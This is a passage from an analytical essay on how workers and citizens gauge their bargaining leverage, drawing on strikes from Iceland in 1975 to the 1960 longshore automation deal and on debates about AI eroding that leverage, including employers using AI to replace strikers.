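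Fish factories closed, and so did many schools and nurseries. The telephone service barely worked, airlines cancelled flights because they had no stewardesses, and bank managers served customers at the counters. Fathers took their children to the office and kept them quiet with sweets and crayons. Shops sold out of sausages, which were quick to cook.

Before that day, anyone could have listed the jobs women did. The strike showed how much other work depended on them, including work that never appeared in the national accounts because it was unpaid. Icelandic women had not meaningfully consented to low wages and a second shift at home, but the country still needed their work. McGuinness's objection and Sharp's claim can therefore both be right.

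Parliament passed a law on equality between women and men the next year, and in 1980 voters chose Vigdís Finnbogadóttir as president. She credited the strike with making her election possible. The number of women in parliament rose from three to nine in 1983. It is hard to say how much of this would have happened anyway, since the United Nations had declared 1975 International Women's Year and women's position was improving in many countries. Pay remained unequal, and Icelandic women walked out over it again several times, most recently on a large scale in 2023.

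A one-day strike can reveal dependence with little hardship, because both sides know when it will end. But it shows only how much the other side depends on the strikers on the first day. Shell's refineries also shut down when their workers walked out in 1962, but the company had much of the work running again within weeks. Had the Icelandic women stayed out for three months, men would have learned some of their jobs, and the women without other income would have run short of money.

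A strike shows only how much others depend on the strikers' work at the time. Software now does much of the work that telephonists and bank clerks did in 1975. When women struck in 2023, schools and nurseries again closed or cut their hours, because machines still could not look after children.

### What automation could take away

Refusal by soldiers and police would be the most serious part of this power to lose, because a government can use loyal forces against every other kind of refusal. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken two ties between a government and its people by automating much of the work of soldiers and police. First, if a government does too much harm to the communities its forces come from, those forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Second, individuals and whole organisations within the forces can refuse particular orders.

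Like a plant full of bottleneck tasks, a chain of command can be stopped at many points. Suppose an order to fire on a crowd must pass through ten officers, each with a 20% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If autonomous weapons reduce the number of officers to two, the chance rises to 64%, though no officer has become more loyal. These figures assume that each officer decides independently. In practice, one refusal may encourage others, and a smaller force has fewer people who might refuse first.

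Surveillance works on the public in much the same way. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, an essay on how AI could reduce rulers' dependence on citizens, cites a 2019 index in which at least 75 of 176 countries were already using AI surveillance. Watching a population once took large numbers of informers and police, but AI makes it possible with far fewer. In the example of the ten protesters, if the government can find the second person and frighten them enough to raise their threshold from 1 back to 2, the protest shrinks to one person, and the other eight may never learn that they would have joined.

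Opponents of a government can use the same technology. Chenoweth's laboratory at Harvard is studying whether AI could help movements plan and find weak points among a regime's supporters. Autonomous forces also need people to maintain, supply and program them, as the essay concedes, and those people could refuse. But there would be fewer of them than soldiers in a conscript army, and a government could choose them for loyalty.

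Governments could also need workers' taxes less. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI systems produce most of a country's output, they will also generate much of its tax revenue, and the state will have less reason to invest in its people's education and productivity. It would resemble a rentier state, with computing in place of oil. In many countries employers already deduct income tax from wages, so most workers can withhold it only by not working. People who had lost their jobs would have no tax on wages to withhold.

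These losses would be harder to see than a loss of leverage in one factory. Refinery workers could watch engineers practising on the equipment, and they bargained every few years with a company that might reveal something about its plans. Governments keep military capabilities secret, and the public has no regular contract negotiations with the army. An order to fire on a large crowd may come once in a generation, if ever. Soldiers who would refuse it have good reason to hide this, and such preference falsification can keep even a ruler from knowing whether the army is reliable. A ruler who replaced half the army with machines would remove a check that no one had been able to measure.

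Tax revenue is a partial exception, because many governments publish how much they collect from wages and from companies, so anyone can follow the ratio from year to year. But a country could come to depend much less on its workers' taxes while still holding elections and paying pensions, and voters would have little reason to look the ratio up.

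## What could reveal a decline before a strike does

A useful warning indicator would have to change before a strike fails, and change because leverage had changed. Published strike statistics fail at least one of these tests. Knowing who could do whose job would be more useful, but outsiders seldom know this, and finding out can reduce the strength a union is trying to measure.

### What strikers gained

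One measure is how much more strikers earn afterwards than similar workers who did not strike. Massenkoff and Wilmers estimated this in *Economic Outcomes of Strikers in an Era of Weak Unions* (2024), using the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which has followed the same American families for decades. Wilmers explains in the podcast episode *The Year of Strikes* (Scholars Strategy Network, 2024) that they compared strikers with non-strikers who had similar jobs and education, first for the 1970s and then for 1981 to 2014. Strikers gained 5–10% in wages before the 1980s but nothing after that, when other surveys and union contracts also showed no gains in hours or benefits.

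Rosenfeld (2006), in *Desperate measures*, had already reached a similar result from records of nearly every authorised strike between 1984 and 2002. He calculated how often workers struck in each industry in each region, and fitted a model of roughly this form:

median pay in year t = a + b_t + c × (strike rate in year t − 1) + other factors.

Here a is a fixed amount for each industry in each region, b_t is a fixed amount for each year, and c is the effect of strikes. Rosenfeld found no reliable sign that c was above zero, even where more than a quarter of workers had union representation. The model covers everyone's pay, so in principle it would also pick up raises that employers gave to avoid a strike. But a few strikes could benefit the strikers and still hardly change a region's median pay.

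These papers appeared 25 and 43 years after the air traffic controllers' defeat. By then, unions had lost well-known strikes at Phelps Dodge, Greyhound, Hormel and Caterpillar, which revealed the decline long before the statistic did. The journal New Labor Forum describes union leaders who had grown used to routine strikes and regular raises and were badly prepared for employers' new aggressiveness.

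Some delay was unavoidable, because the measure gets less precise as strikes get rarer. Suppose a survey includes 100 strikers a year, and individual raises typically differ from the average by 20 percentage points. The standard error of the average gain is then about 2 points, so a drop from 7.5% to nothing would be clear within a year. If the number of strikers falls by 90%, the standard error rises to more than 6 points, and a gain of 7.5% would exceed two standard errors only with about 29 strikers, or three years of data. In practice it would take longer, since people in the same strike get the same settlement, but the loss of precision hardly explains a delay of decades.

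Missing data also makes a decline hard to perceive. In 1982, after budget cuts, the Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped collecting data on strikes by fewer than 1,000 workers. Rosenfeld says these made up more than nine-tenths of all strikes, and that quantitative research on strikes almost disappeared afterward.

### Fewer people on strike

The number of people who strike is available much sooner. Massenkoff and Wilmers report that strike participation fell by 90% between 1970 and 2000. Strikes at large firms began to decline in the mid-1970s, according to Equitable Growth's *The once and future role of strikes in ensuring U.S. worker power*, so anyone watching this figure could have seen the decline several years before 1981.

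But the figure would have been hard to interpret. Unions were replacing some strikes with holdouts, and theories differ on whether weaker unions strike more or less. *Strikes and Wages* (1988), an early version of David Card's study of Canadian contracts, found that rising unemployment made strikes less likely, so a recession alone could reduce the number of strikes. Shrinking unions also have fewer members who could strike. Between 1984 and 2002, the share of private-sector workers in unions fell by 40%, while the number of strikes fell by more than two-thirds. Since the workforce did not shrink, strikes per union member fell by at least 44%. Falling membership therefore doesn't explain the whole decline, but a change in tactics might explain the rest.

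### What a gain of zero can hide

Wilmers offers two explanations for the vanished gains. Employers may have made strikes less effective by hiring permanent replacements, or unions may have begun striking mainly to prevent cuts. A 2003 strike by grocery workers in southern California looks like an attempt to prevent cuts. About 21,000 walked out, and rival chains locked out 49,000 more. Five months later the workers accepted a pay freeze, higher health contributions and a lower pay scale for new employees. A comparison of wages would show no gain from this strike. If the employers would otherwise have cut pay by 10%, the strike saved the workers that 10%, but nobody observed what the employers would have done without a strike.

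The measure captures what workers gain by striking, so it can also miss what they gain from latent leverage, the ability to threaten a strike. If one employer gives an 8% raise to avoid a strike, and workers elsewhere strike and also get 8%, striking appears to gain nothing, even though both groups have plenty of leverage.

Even so, the break around 1981 is hard to dismiss. If the unions that gave up striking were those with the least to gain, the average gain among the rest should have risen, but it fell to zero. If strikes became defensive because employers were demanding cuts, employers must have thought they could get them. But cheap imports might have given them that confidence by shrinking the surplus, which lowers pay without making workers easier to replace. The pay figures strongly suggest that strikers' position got worse, but it is hard to tell from them which source of power strikers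 had lost.

### The teachers

American schoolteachers kept a good deal of leverage through the same period. In *The Effects of Teacher Strikes On Compensation, Working Conditions, and Productivity*, Lyon, Kraft and Steinberg (2026) used about 90,000 news articles and other records to list 745 strikes in 592 school districts between 2007 and 2024. They compared districts before and after their first strike with districts that had none. Pay in the two groups had moved roughly in parallel for the five years beforehand. By the fifth year after a strike, pay and benefits were 6% higher ($7,629 a year per teacher) than they would otherwise have been, and there was half a pupil fewer per teacher.

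The estimated gain was 8% compared with districts in states that had no strikes, but only 3% compared with districts in states that did. Lyon and colleagues suggest that nearby districts may have raised pay to avoid strikes of their own, which would shrink the difference. If so, part of the gap between 3% and 8% is rare evidence of the leverage workers can have without striking, though the two groups of states may differ in other ways.

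Teachers gained from striking only in states where it was illegal. Pay in those states was up to 17% higher four years after a strike, while the estimates for states with legal strikes were slightly below zero. This is probably because unions need a stronger case before they risk penalties, rather than because breaking the law makes strikes work. The districts with illegal strikes did start out with lower pay and spending. The average gain from striking therefore depends on how readily unions strike as well as how strong they are.

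Most of these strikes lasted two days or less. They put little financial pressure on districts, because districts do not depend on sales, but parents immediately have to find childcare or miss work. An earlier version of the study, *The Causes and Consequences of U.S. Teacher Strikes* (2024), explains why teachers are hard to replace. States require degrees and licences, a large strike needs more substitutes than exist, and someone must look after the children. Class sizes had held steady or fallen even as schools used more technology. According to a Bureau of Labor Statistics summary of that version, 23% of the strikes brought no wage gains.

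Teachers struck so rarely that their strike record alone would have made them look weak. The median year had 14 strikes nationwide, and fewer than 5% of districts had even one over 17 years. The pay estimates are more informative but out of date, because their financial data end with the 2019–20 school year.

### Who else could do the work

A more direct approach is to ask how an employer would manage without its workers. None of the possible sources needs a failed strike.

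| Indicator | What it measures | How early it moves | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short stoppage | Output lost in the first hours or days | Only when people stop work | Managers may need a few weeks to restart |
| Running short-staffed in a storm or epidemic | Output with few people on site | At unpredictable times | Absent staff can still help by phone, and maintenance can wait a week |
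| The employer's plan for a strike | How long managers expect to last | Possibly years ahead | It is usually confidential, and may never have had a rehearsal |
| A count of who can do each critical task | How many more stand-ins the employer needs | As soon as someone gets training or a machine arrives | Stand-ins may be out of practice or refuse to cross a picket line |

The count is the most promising of these, because it can change while a strike would still stop everything. In the earlier plant with 100 tasks, workers kept their full power until the company automated the 80th. But the gap between the number of tasks that needed people and the number managers could cover was already shrinking. It was 80 at first, 40 when 60 tasks needed people, and 10 when 30 did. A union that tracked this gap could have foreseen the loss of the workers' power years ahead, even though pay per worker was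 rising.

A count of stand-ins has to cover each task separately. If stand-ins work 12-hour shifts every day, as Shell's did, two people can staff one post around the clock, so a site with six critical posts would need 12. If the company has 20 but only one of them can run the boiler, it still cannot operate for long. Training a second boiler operator would let it run, without any visible change in the payroll or equipment.

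Like the record of frozen lakes, the result could be a yes or no, showing whether a site could run for 30 days without its workforce. The terms need definitions; "run", for example, could mean producing at least half of normal output at normal safety standards. A month is long enough to allow for a slow restart. For Shell's refineries in the summer of 1962, the right answer was probably yes, though the first day of the strike suggested otherwise. Because the answer changes only after the leverage has gone, the result should also include how far the site is from a yes.

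Even an imperfect answer would be far more informative than another year without a strike. The union in the earlier example has gone ten years without a strike and has about a 40% chance of having become weak. If assessors answered yes for 90% of the sites that could run without their workers and, wrongly, for 20% of those that could not, a yes would raise that probability to 75% and a no would lower it to 8%, whereas the ten years without a strike had barely changed it.

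No single group could answer well. Managers know whom they have trained and what equipment is on order, but may never have tried to run the site for more than a weekend. Workers know which jobs depend on unwritten tricks and which supervisors last used the controls ten years ago. Equipment makers know what their machines can do at other sites. Each side in a dispute would also have reason to slant its answer, so an outsider with access to both would be better placed to answer.

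A partial precedent is the US Department of Labor's study, in 1963 and 1964, of manpower use and job security in the longshore industry. The study's director acknowledged to the National Academy of Arbitrators that a long strike after the next negotiations raised doubts about whether the study had improved labour relations.

An outside body could protect individual unions by publishing only totals. Suppose it reported that 4 of 40 refineries could run without their workers, and four years later that 12 could. Of the 36 that had depended on their workers, 8 no longer did, or about 6% a year. A union could use that rate as a starting estimate for its own site. But employers would read the report too, and those that still depended on their workers would learn how many of their rivals no longer did.

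### What a test costs

A union that tests its strength openly also shows the employer the result. Suppose an employer pays 50 a year because it believes a strike would ruin it, and would pay only 20 if it knew a strike would not. The union thinks there is a 60% chance that it still has its leverage. An open test would then leave it with 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38 on average, compared with 50 if it doesn't test. If the test shows that the leverage is gone, the union loses 30 a year. But if the employer already has doubts and pays only 35, a strong union gains by proving its strength, which gives some support to Hicks's view that unions should not let their weapons rust.

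Tests also give employers practice and a reason to prepare, as they did at the refineries and in air traffic control. Even a delay can help an employer. In December 1971, union president Harry Bridges postponed resuming a strike on the West Coast docks. According to Boyden's *Why the 1971-72 ILWU Strike Failed*, the number of ships the strike could have trapped in port fell from 230 to 47 in under four weeks.

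Striking may also harm individual strikers. Dale‐Olsen and Svarstad, in *Strike, Wage Bargaining and the Cost of Conflict*, used Norwegian records from 2015 to 2019 to follow hotel and restaurant workers after a large strike in 2016. The strike won the sector a right to bargain over wages locally, but the strikers ended up with lower hourly wages and weaker ties to the labour market, and were more likely to receive welfare benefits.

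A private count avoids most of this and gives a union time to trade its leverage while the employer still values it. Suppose workers get 50 a year and expect machines to reduce that to 20 after three years. If they wait, they will receive 3 × 50 + 7 × 20 = 290 over ten years. If the employer instead agrees to pay them 35 a year for ten years in return for installing the machines now, they will receive 350. An employer might accept because it does not expect the workers' position to weaken so soon, or because having the machines early is worth the extra money.

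### The longshore agreement of 1960

The International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union made a trade of this kind in 1960, when the best evidence of its power was 12 years old. It had last struck the whole West Coast in 1948, closing the ports for more than three months. The employers gave in, according to the Civil Rights and Labor History Consortium at the University of Washington. The union did not strike the whole coast again until 1971.

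Its leaders had better evidence about the work itself. IBEW 1245's *Longshoremen in 1960 found a way to defend themselves in an industry* (2017), a history by an electrical workers' union, says that unloading 10,000 tons of sugar took 6,650 hours of labour when it came in sacks and 1,000 once ships carried it loose. Forklifts had left some men with so little to do that people called them "witnesses". Oakland Museum of California's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement*, which draws on a book about the deal, says that containers later cut the hours per ship from 11,088 to about 850. Longshoremen could see these changes from the dock, whereas refinery workers had to guess what engineers could do with a new control room.

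Employers also discussed mechanisation openly. An arbitration award of June 1957, published by the employers' organisation, the Pacific Maritime Association (1957), records that both sides were concerned about mechanisation but drew different conclusions. The same year, Bridges asked a union caucus in Portland whether to continue what he called "guerrilla resistance" or to bargain for specific benefits in return for more flexibility.

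The hours showed how many jobs were at risk, but not whether a smaller crew could still close a port. Bridges based his judgement about leverage partly on politics. According to Boyden, Bridges told members that if they did not compromise, they would probably lose their working conditions and even the union, because government and employers were hostile to "featherbedding" (pay for unnecessary workers).

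ILWU Local 19's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement (M&M)* (1960) let employers change methods, use labour-saving machines and stop hiring unnecessary men, as long as they kept the work safe and did not overload individuals. In return, employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million. According to the Western Canadian Lumber Worker's *One Union's plan for automation* (1964), $3 million of each yearly payment was the men's "share of the machine", which paid for early retirement and other benefits, and the other $2 million bought out their rights under the old work rules.

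Fully registered longshoremen got a guarantee against layoffs and a minimum of 35 hours' pay a week if mechanisation reduced their work. They could retire at 62 on $220 a month, or work until 65 and collect the same money as a lump sum of $7,920. Deaths and ordinary retirements were already removing about 4% of the workforce each year, enough to shrink it by a fifth over the agreement without any dismissals.

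In protecting its members' incomes, the union also gave up an easy way to test how much power it still had. In the 1930s longshoremen had stopped work hundreds of times over conditions on particular ships, and a short stoppage could wipe out an employer's profit on a voyage. Union leaders had discouraged these stoppages since about the time of the Second World War. Under the 1960 agreement, men had to keep working during a dispute unless health or safety was at stake, and a stoppage could cut the fund by up to $13,650 a day.

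Newer workers bore much of the burden. Lim (2015), in *Automation and San Francisco Class "B" Longshoremen*, describes 743 men who joined the San Francisco docks in 1959 with second-class status, about 60% of them young Black men. They got the jobs left over by fully registered men and had no share in the fund. Lim argues that employers raised output with heavier loads, smaller gangs and faster work before they brought in new machines. Eighty-two of the men lost their registration in 1963, and some fought for 18 years to get their jobs back.

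Outsiders admired the deal. Time's *The Man Who Made The Most of Automation* quotes a former labour secretary who ranked Bridges second only to the miners' leader John L. Lewis in dealing with automation. Members' support fell from two to one in the vote on the first agreement to seven to five on its 1966 successor, according to the socialist group Workers' Liberty. The second agreement let employers hire equipment operators permanently instead of through the union's hall, which had shared out work equally. By Boyden's account, most of the men who still relied on the hall were down to three days' work a week.

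West Coast longshoremen voted 9,317 to 343 to strike in 1971, according to Imbagliazzo's *The 71' ILWU Strike Vote!*. About 12,000 of them closed all 24 West Coast ports, and the dispute lasted 134 days, interrupted by a court injunction. They failed to end permanent hiring, and a federal pay board cut their raise by a quarter. Johnston, in the *Journal of Labor and Society*, concludes that the union had little leverage, and stresses inflation and a hostile government. Boyden adds that the union had no strike fund, that its members kept loading military cargo for the big shipping lines, and that other goods went through Canada. Because these factors also affected the outcome, the strike does not show how much containers had weakened the longshoremen.

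Bridges may also have given up too much in 1960. Boyden, who is hostile to him, argues that he wrongly assumed the union was weak, and that the two agreements brought employers hundreds of millions of dollars in extra profit. If that is even roughly right, $29 million was a low price for the first agreement. It could still have been a good price if employers would soon have broken the work rules anyway, but nobody tested that at the time.

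The East Coast dockers' union resisted automation and, by Boyden's count, struck six times while the West Coast union stayed at work. Eighteen of its members did work that 12 men did in the West, and the union eventually won a guaranteed annual income for members who lost hours to containers. Levinson, a historian of the shipping container, notes that a tax on containers was still funding that income in New York in 2005.

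## The dispute over how much leverage people have as AI spreads

Harry Bridges could count the hours that new ways of handling cargo would save. Nobody has an equally plain figure for AI, and two serious assessments reach opposite conclusions about how much leverage it leaves people. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose most of their influence without recognising what they had. Britain's Trades Union Congress, a federation of unions, takes the other view. Its *Workers actually have significant leverage on AI right now* (July 2026) urges workers to use that leverage while it lasts.

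### An absence nobody has seen

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate their argument with a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it mostly out of self-interest, to people who can pay. Most of those people can pay because they do useful work themselves. The economy therefore serves the public fairly well without anyone intending it to.

People also influence the economy and the state on purpose, by voting, boycotting or striking, and these acts leave records. They have another kind of influence because others need their work and spending. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this kind matters more, but it leaves hardly any records.

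It is hard to judge how much leverage people get from the economy's and government's dependence on their labour, because every society so far has had that dependence and there is none without it for comparison. Oil states come closest, but even they need people to run the wells and protect their rulers.

Growth could hide this loss, just as it can hide a fall in labour's share of income. Kulveit and colleagues compare the loss to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce more elaborate art and reach a wider audience than before but have little influence over the states around them. Someone who looked only at the art would see a revival and miss that lack of influence.

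Consumers could lose influence in the same way. Their spending makes up about 70% of American GDP. Suppose that GDP triples from 100 to 300 while the consumer share falls to 35%. Households would be richer, spending 105 instead of 70, but businesses would depend on them for only about a third of sales and would worry much less about a consumer boycott. This loss would at least show up in the national accounts, making it easier to track than the strength of an untested strike threat.

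Some critics accept the mechanism but dispute how much influence people had to begin with. Kulveit and colleagues assume that today's institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that ordinary citizens generally lose when they disagree with economic elites or organised interests. If that is right, much of the decline may have come before AI, and a public that has already lost influence may be worse at noticing further losses. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this objection in a footnote, where they claim only that some alignment exists and that AI threatens it. The argument still holds in that form, but anyone who measures the loss from 2025 may be using a baseline that had already fallen.

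A more basic objection is that people might notice their bargaining power declining. Kulveit and colleagues raise this objection, and their answer is mostly that coordination would be hard, since companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that don't. This explains why people might be unable to stop the process, but it does little to show that they would not see it happening.

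Capable AI might also help people notice that their bargaining power is declining. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to protect that power. A company's perfectly obedient system would still help the company replace its staff. A union could use its own system to estimate how fast this was happening, but the estimate would depend on information the company holds.

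### The case for leverage now

The TUC is optimistic because it thinks employers and politicians both need workers to go along with AI. Employers want gains from AI but mostly aren't getting them, because redesigning work takes knowledge that staff have and managers lack. Ford, for example, rehired veteran engineers after failures in its AI systems. Politicians want businesses to adopt AI but fear a backlash from voters.

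In the workplace, people can use this leverage without striking. Staff can come in every day and do their jobs but decline to explain which steps in a process matter. This stops improvement without stopping production. According to the TUC, many workers already hide their use of AI for fear that employers will give them more to do.

The argument depends on AI adoption being weak, and the TUC's main figure is that only one in six British firms is taking up AI. That figure counts firms regardless of their size. In a group of 60 firms, ten might employ 500 people each and the other 50 might employ 20 each. If only the ten large firms used AI, one firm in six would have adopted it, but five workers in six would have an employer that uses it. Any AI use that staff hide from their employers would widen the gap between reported and actual use.

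Sales figures also point to faster adoption. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). This casts doubt on the description of demand as "weak", but it does not refute the claim about productivity, because customers can buy a lot of AI and still get poor returns from it.

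The TUC is right that mass layoffs of office workers have not arrived, but layoffs are a late sign. Jacobin's *The Bosses' Oldest Dream* (2026) cites a Stanford analysis of payroll data in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fields most exposed to AI fell by 16% in just over a year. That looks like companies shrinking quietly, by hiring fewer people instead of dismissing them.

*Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs* (Deminne, 2026) describes a report published in October by Local 34, which represents nearly 4,000 clerical and technical workers at Yale University. The report is about what the union calls "passive automation". The union says that Yale's use of AI is shrinking the workforce without mass layoffs. Its report is evidence that a union can detect a decline in its bargaining power without a failed strike. But a falling headcount does not show how long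 Yale could manage without the workers who remain.

The premise that employers need their staff's expertise is better supported, even where AI is strongest. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). This suggests that a strike by its engineers would hurt the company, though less so if a few managers could do the steering. The percentage doesn't show how many people that would take.

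Workers' bargaining power is short-lived if it rests on AI being expensive. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an AI system that costs five times as much as a worker would cost the same after seven and a half months. The real delay is probably longer, because jobs are messier than benchmarks.

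### How both could be right

The TUC describes a "window of leverage", which implies that the leverage is temporary. Kulveit and colleagues describe leverage declining but give no dates. A simple calculation shows how the same staff could have leverage one year and less of it a few years later.

Suppose an AI system will save an employer 20 a year once it works properly. It will work at once if the staff help, but without their help the employer will need three years to find out what they know. Their help is therefore worth 3 × 20 = 60, and under the equal-split rule they can claim 30. Now suppose better AI cuts the delay to six months. Their help is then worth 10, and they can claim 5, even though their skills and the system's annual savings haven't changed.

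Staff also use up this kind of leverage by cooperating. An engineer who has written down how a process works can't take the knowledge back, whereas strikers who return to work can strike again. Staff who cooperate before bargaining may have nothing left to bargain with. Their leverage can also fall suddenly if it depended on one remaining task that was holding up everything else, and that task no longer needs them.

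The two positions conflict over what workers can gain from their leverage. The TUC wants lasting rights, including a legal right to shape how employers use AI in ways that greatly affect workers. *Strike while AI is hot*, from the British think tank IPPR, similarly proposes requiring employers to disclose their use of AI and consult staff about it, and putting workers on company boards. If such rights outlast the leverage that won them, workers need that leverage only for a short time.

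Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that protections would outlast the need for people's labour, since on their account states extended rights largely because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. The longshore agreements are some evidence to the contrary, because New York dockers kept their guaranteed income for decades after containers had eliminated most of their work. But the government that let that arrangement stand still needed most of its citizens' labour, a condition that Kulveit and colleagues expect to disappear.

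### Unions on both sides

American unions disagree about AI partly because some of their members build its data centres. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, reports that spending on data centre construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July and accounted for all of that month's growth in nonresidential construction. Excluding data centres, private nonresidential construction spending in June was nearly 8% lower than a year earlier. In Northern Virginia, one local of the electricians' union has taken on hundreds of new apprentices because of the work.

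In March a coalition of 14 construction unions announced a training partnership with OpenAI, and in April a labour agreement for a data centre campus in Michigan. Construction unions have also lobbied against state and national limits on building data centres. In August an official of the Virginia electricians argued in the *New York Times* that the public should support the centres. The president of a union of office workers answered in the *Guardian* that labour should unite against the centres because of the technology they make possible.

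This split gives leverage to workers who have less reason to use it. Electricians could delay data centres that investors want finished quickly, so AI companies have good reason to keep them content. Office workers have more to fear from AI but cannot halt construction. The electricians' leverage may not last, since a finished data centre needs far fewer of them than one under construction.

Unions outside construction have made similar choices. Mills Rodrigo reports that the American Federation of Teachers runs an AI training academy for teachers with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that its president does not support a national halt to data centre construction. He adds that the AFL-CIO's leaders have been reluctant to side with the seven in ten Americans who oppose data centres near their homes. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) reports that union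 leaders who embrace AI have met resistance from the rank and file. Those members may be overrating their strength, as the air traffic controllers did, or they may see a threat that their leaders do not.

When unions oppose AI, they mostly bargain over how it is used. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* says contracts have already limited surveillance and protected some workers from displacement. In February, New York nurses won AI safeguards and a 12% raise in a tentative deal to end a monthlong strike, Fortune reported.

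Journalists have been especially active. About 150 staff at ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, went on strike for 24 hours on 8 April after more than two years without a first contract, according to Poynter (2026). The Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall* says the contract would have included a ban on AI-related layoffs. CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026) calls the strike the first authorised at a major news organisation partly over how it would use AI. According to their union's account in Press Gazette, journalists at Politico won an arbitration over AI tools, one of which had posted summaries with factual errors on the home page without human editing.

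These contract terms protect jobs and standards, but they protect leverage only indirectly. A ban on AI layoffs does not stop an employer from learning to operate without its staff. American employers may also be free to drop such terms once bargaining reaches an impasse, which is often when a strike is most likely.

### Using AI to cover for strikers

Reports from five disputes since the start of 2024 describe employers using AI in place of strikers, considering doing so, or being offered AI for that purpose.

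The earliest case is from the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette*, which printed an illustration made with AI on 21 January 2024, in the 16th month of a strike. The Newspaper Guild of Pittsburgh's *AI Will Not Scab Us* (2024) announced a formal grievance, and a month later the Newspaper Guild of Pittsburgh (2024) said the company had rejected it without giving reasons. The image replaced work a striking illustrator might have done, but the paper had also hired at least 26 people to replace newsroom strikers, and they did far more to keep it publishing.

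Boston University is the best documented case because the employer's words are public. On 27 March 2024, two days after graduate workers walked out, Stan Sclaroff, the dean of arts and sciences, emailed faculty suggestions for keeping classes running. Inside Higher Ed obtained the email, and The Daily Free Press, the student newspaper, verified it. One suggestion was to use generative AI to give feedback or "facilitate 'discussion'" on readings. The university denied that it planned to replace teaching assistants with AI and called the tools one of about a dozen possibilities.

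Professors would have had to carry out the suggestion, and some refused. One told The Daily Free Press that AI could not provide an authentic education, and another wanted to respect the strike. Neither newspaper reported a class in which AI had taken over. At that point, the university could use AI against the strike only with the help of people who sympathised with the strikers.

That autumn, technology staff at the *New York Times* went on strike, and the chief executive of the AI company Perplexity offered the paper his company's services. He later said he had meant to offer technical support on a day of heavy traffic, not to replace anyone. Vogt and Subasinghe, two lawyers who work on labour rights, point out that providing that support was the strikers' job.

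In December 2024, nearly 500 journalists at the *Guardian* struck over the sale of its sister paper, the *Observer*. Tom Davies told fellow union members that managers had used an AI tool called Headline Helper to help put out a skeleton website and newspaper, and that this broke an agreement to consult staff before introducing AI (London Freelance Branch, *Reform needed at the Guardian*). Managers dispute details of the claims, according to *As AI reshapes newsrooms, leading media outlets are charting different paths* (Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026). The owners signed the sale by the end of the second of four strike days, so AI headlines probably had little effect on the outcome.

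The newest case has the weakest evidence. Harvard's graduate workers ended a 40-day strike on 1 June 2026 without a contract. Particle News, a news summary site, says that the union accused the university of hiring replacements and, in some cases, using rushed AI grading. The union's announcement, HGSU-UAW's *Harvard Graduate Students Union Ends Historic 40-Day Strike* (2026), stresses the strike's disruption of teaching and research. Harvard Magazine's *Graduate Student Workers End Strike* describes closed laboratories and faculty scrambling to teach and grade. Harvard improved its benefits offer and increased its proposed four-year raise from 11% to 12%.

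As far as the accounts show, people did most of the substitute work in these disputes, and four of the five took place when only the AI of 2024 was available. They are therefore poor evidence of what an employer could do with the systems available at the end of 2026. But they suggest that strikers may find it hard to tell how their work is being done. Davies said that the union discovered the *Guardian*'s use of AI only after the strike, although Vogt and Subasinghe write that odd headlines made journalists suspicious during it. Refinery workers in 1962 at least knew that engineers were inside running the units. A headline on a website doesn't show who or what wrote it, and better software would remove the oddities that made journalists suspicious.

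### The law on automating during a strike

American law treats strikers differently depending on why they walked out. According to Gantt, a Harvard law student, an employer can never permanently replace people who strike over an unfair labour practice, whether with other workers or with technology. Workers who strike over pay and conditions, known as economic strikers, have less protection. The Pittsburgh unions described their strikes as unfair labour practice strikes.

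In *Mackay Radio* (1938), the Supreme Court affirmed employers' right to replace strikers permanently to keep a business going. In *Fleetwood Trailer* (1967), it held that an employer who refuses to take strikers back must show "legitimate and substantial business justifications", and mentioned in passing that eliminating a job to improve efficiency might count as one. Some lower courts have since let employers refuse to reinstate strikers whose jobs no longer made economic sense. But another court found that an employer who had hired permanent replacements in secret had an unlawful purpose.

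None of these cases directly covers permanent replacement by machines. Gantt proposes that when an employer starts automating after a strike has begun, the labour board should presume retaliation unless the employer proves that it had already automated much of the work, or that the technology improved enough during the strike to make human replacements more expensive than machines. The first defence would favour employers that prepared early, whose workers are also the least likely to know that their leverage has gone. The second would be easier to make when AI is improving quickly.

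The proposal also concerns permanent automation, but an employer could defeat a strike by using an AI system for six weeks and then taking everyone back, without eliminating any jobs.

International standards are stricter about temporary replacement. For over 70 years, a committee of the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, has defined the scope of the right to strike. It regards hiring workers to break a strike as a serious violation of freedom of association, except in essential services where the law forbids strikes or when a strike would cause an acute national crisis. The committee has not yet considered a case about AI, but Vogt and Subasinghe argue that the same rule should apply, because its purpose is to stop employers from carrying on as if there were no strike, whether a person or a program does the work. However, the committee cannot compel governments to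 follow its conclusions, and the United States already allows human replacements that the committee would condemn.

### What publics and parliaments notice

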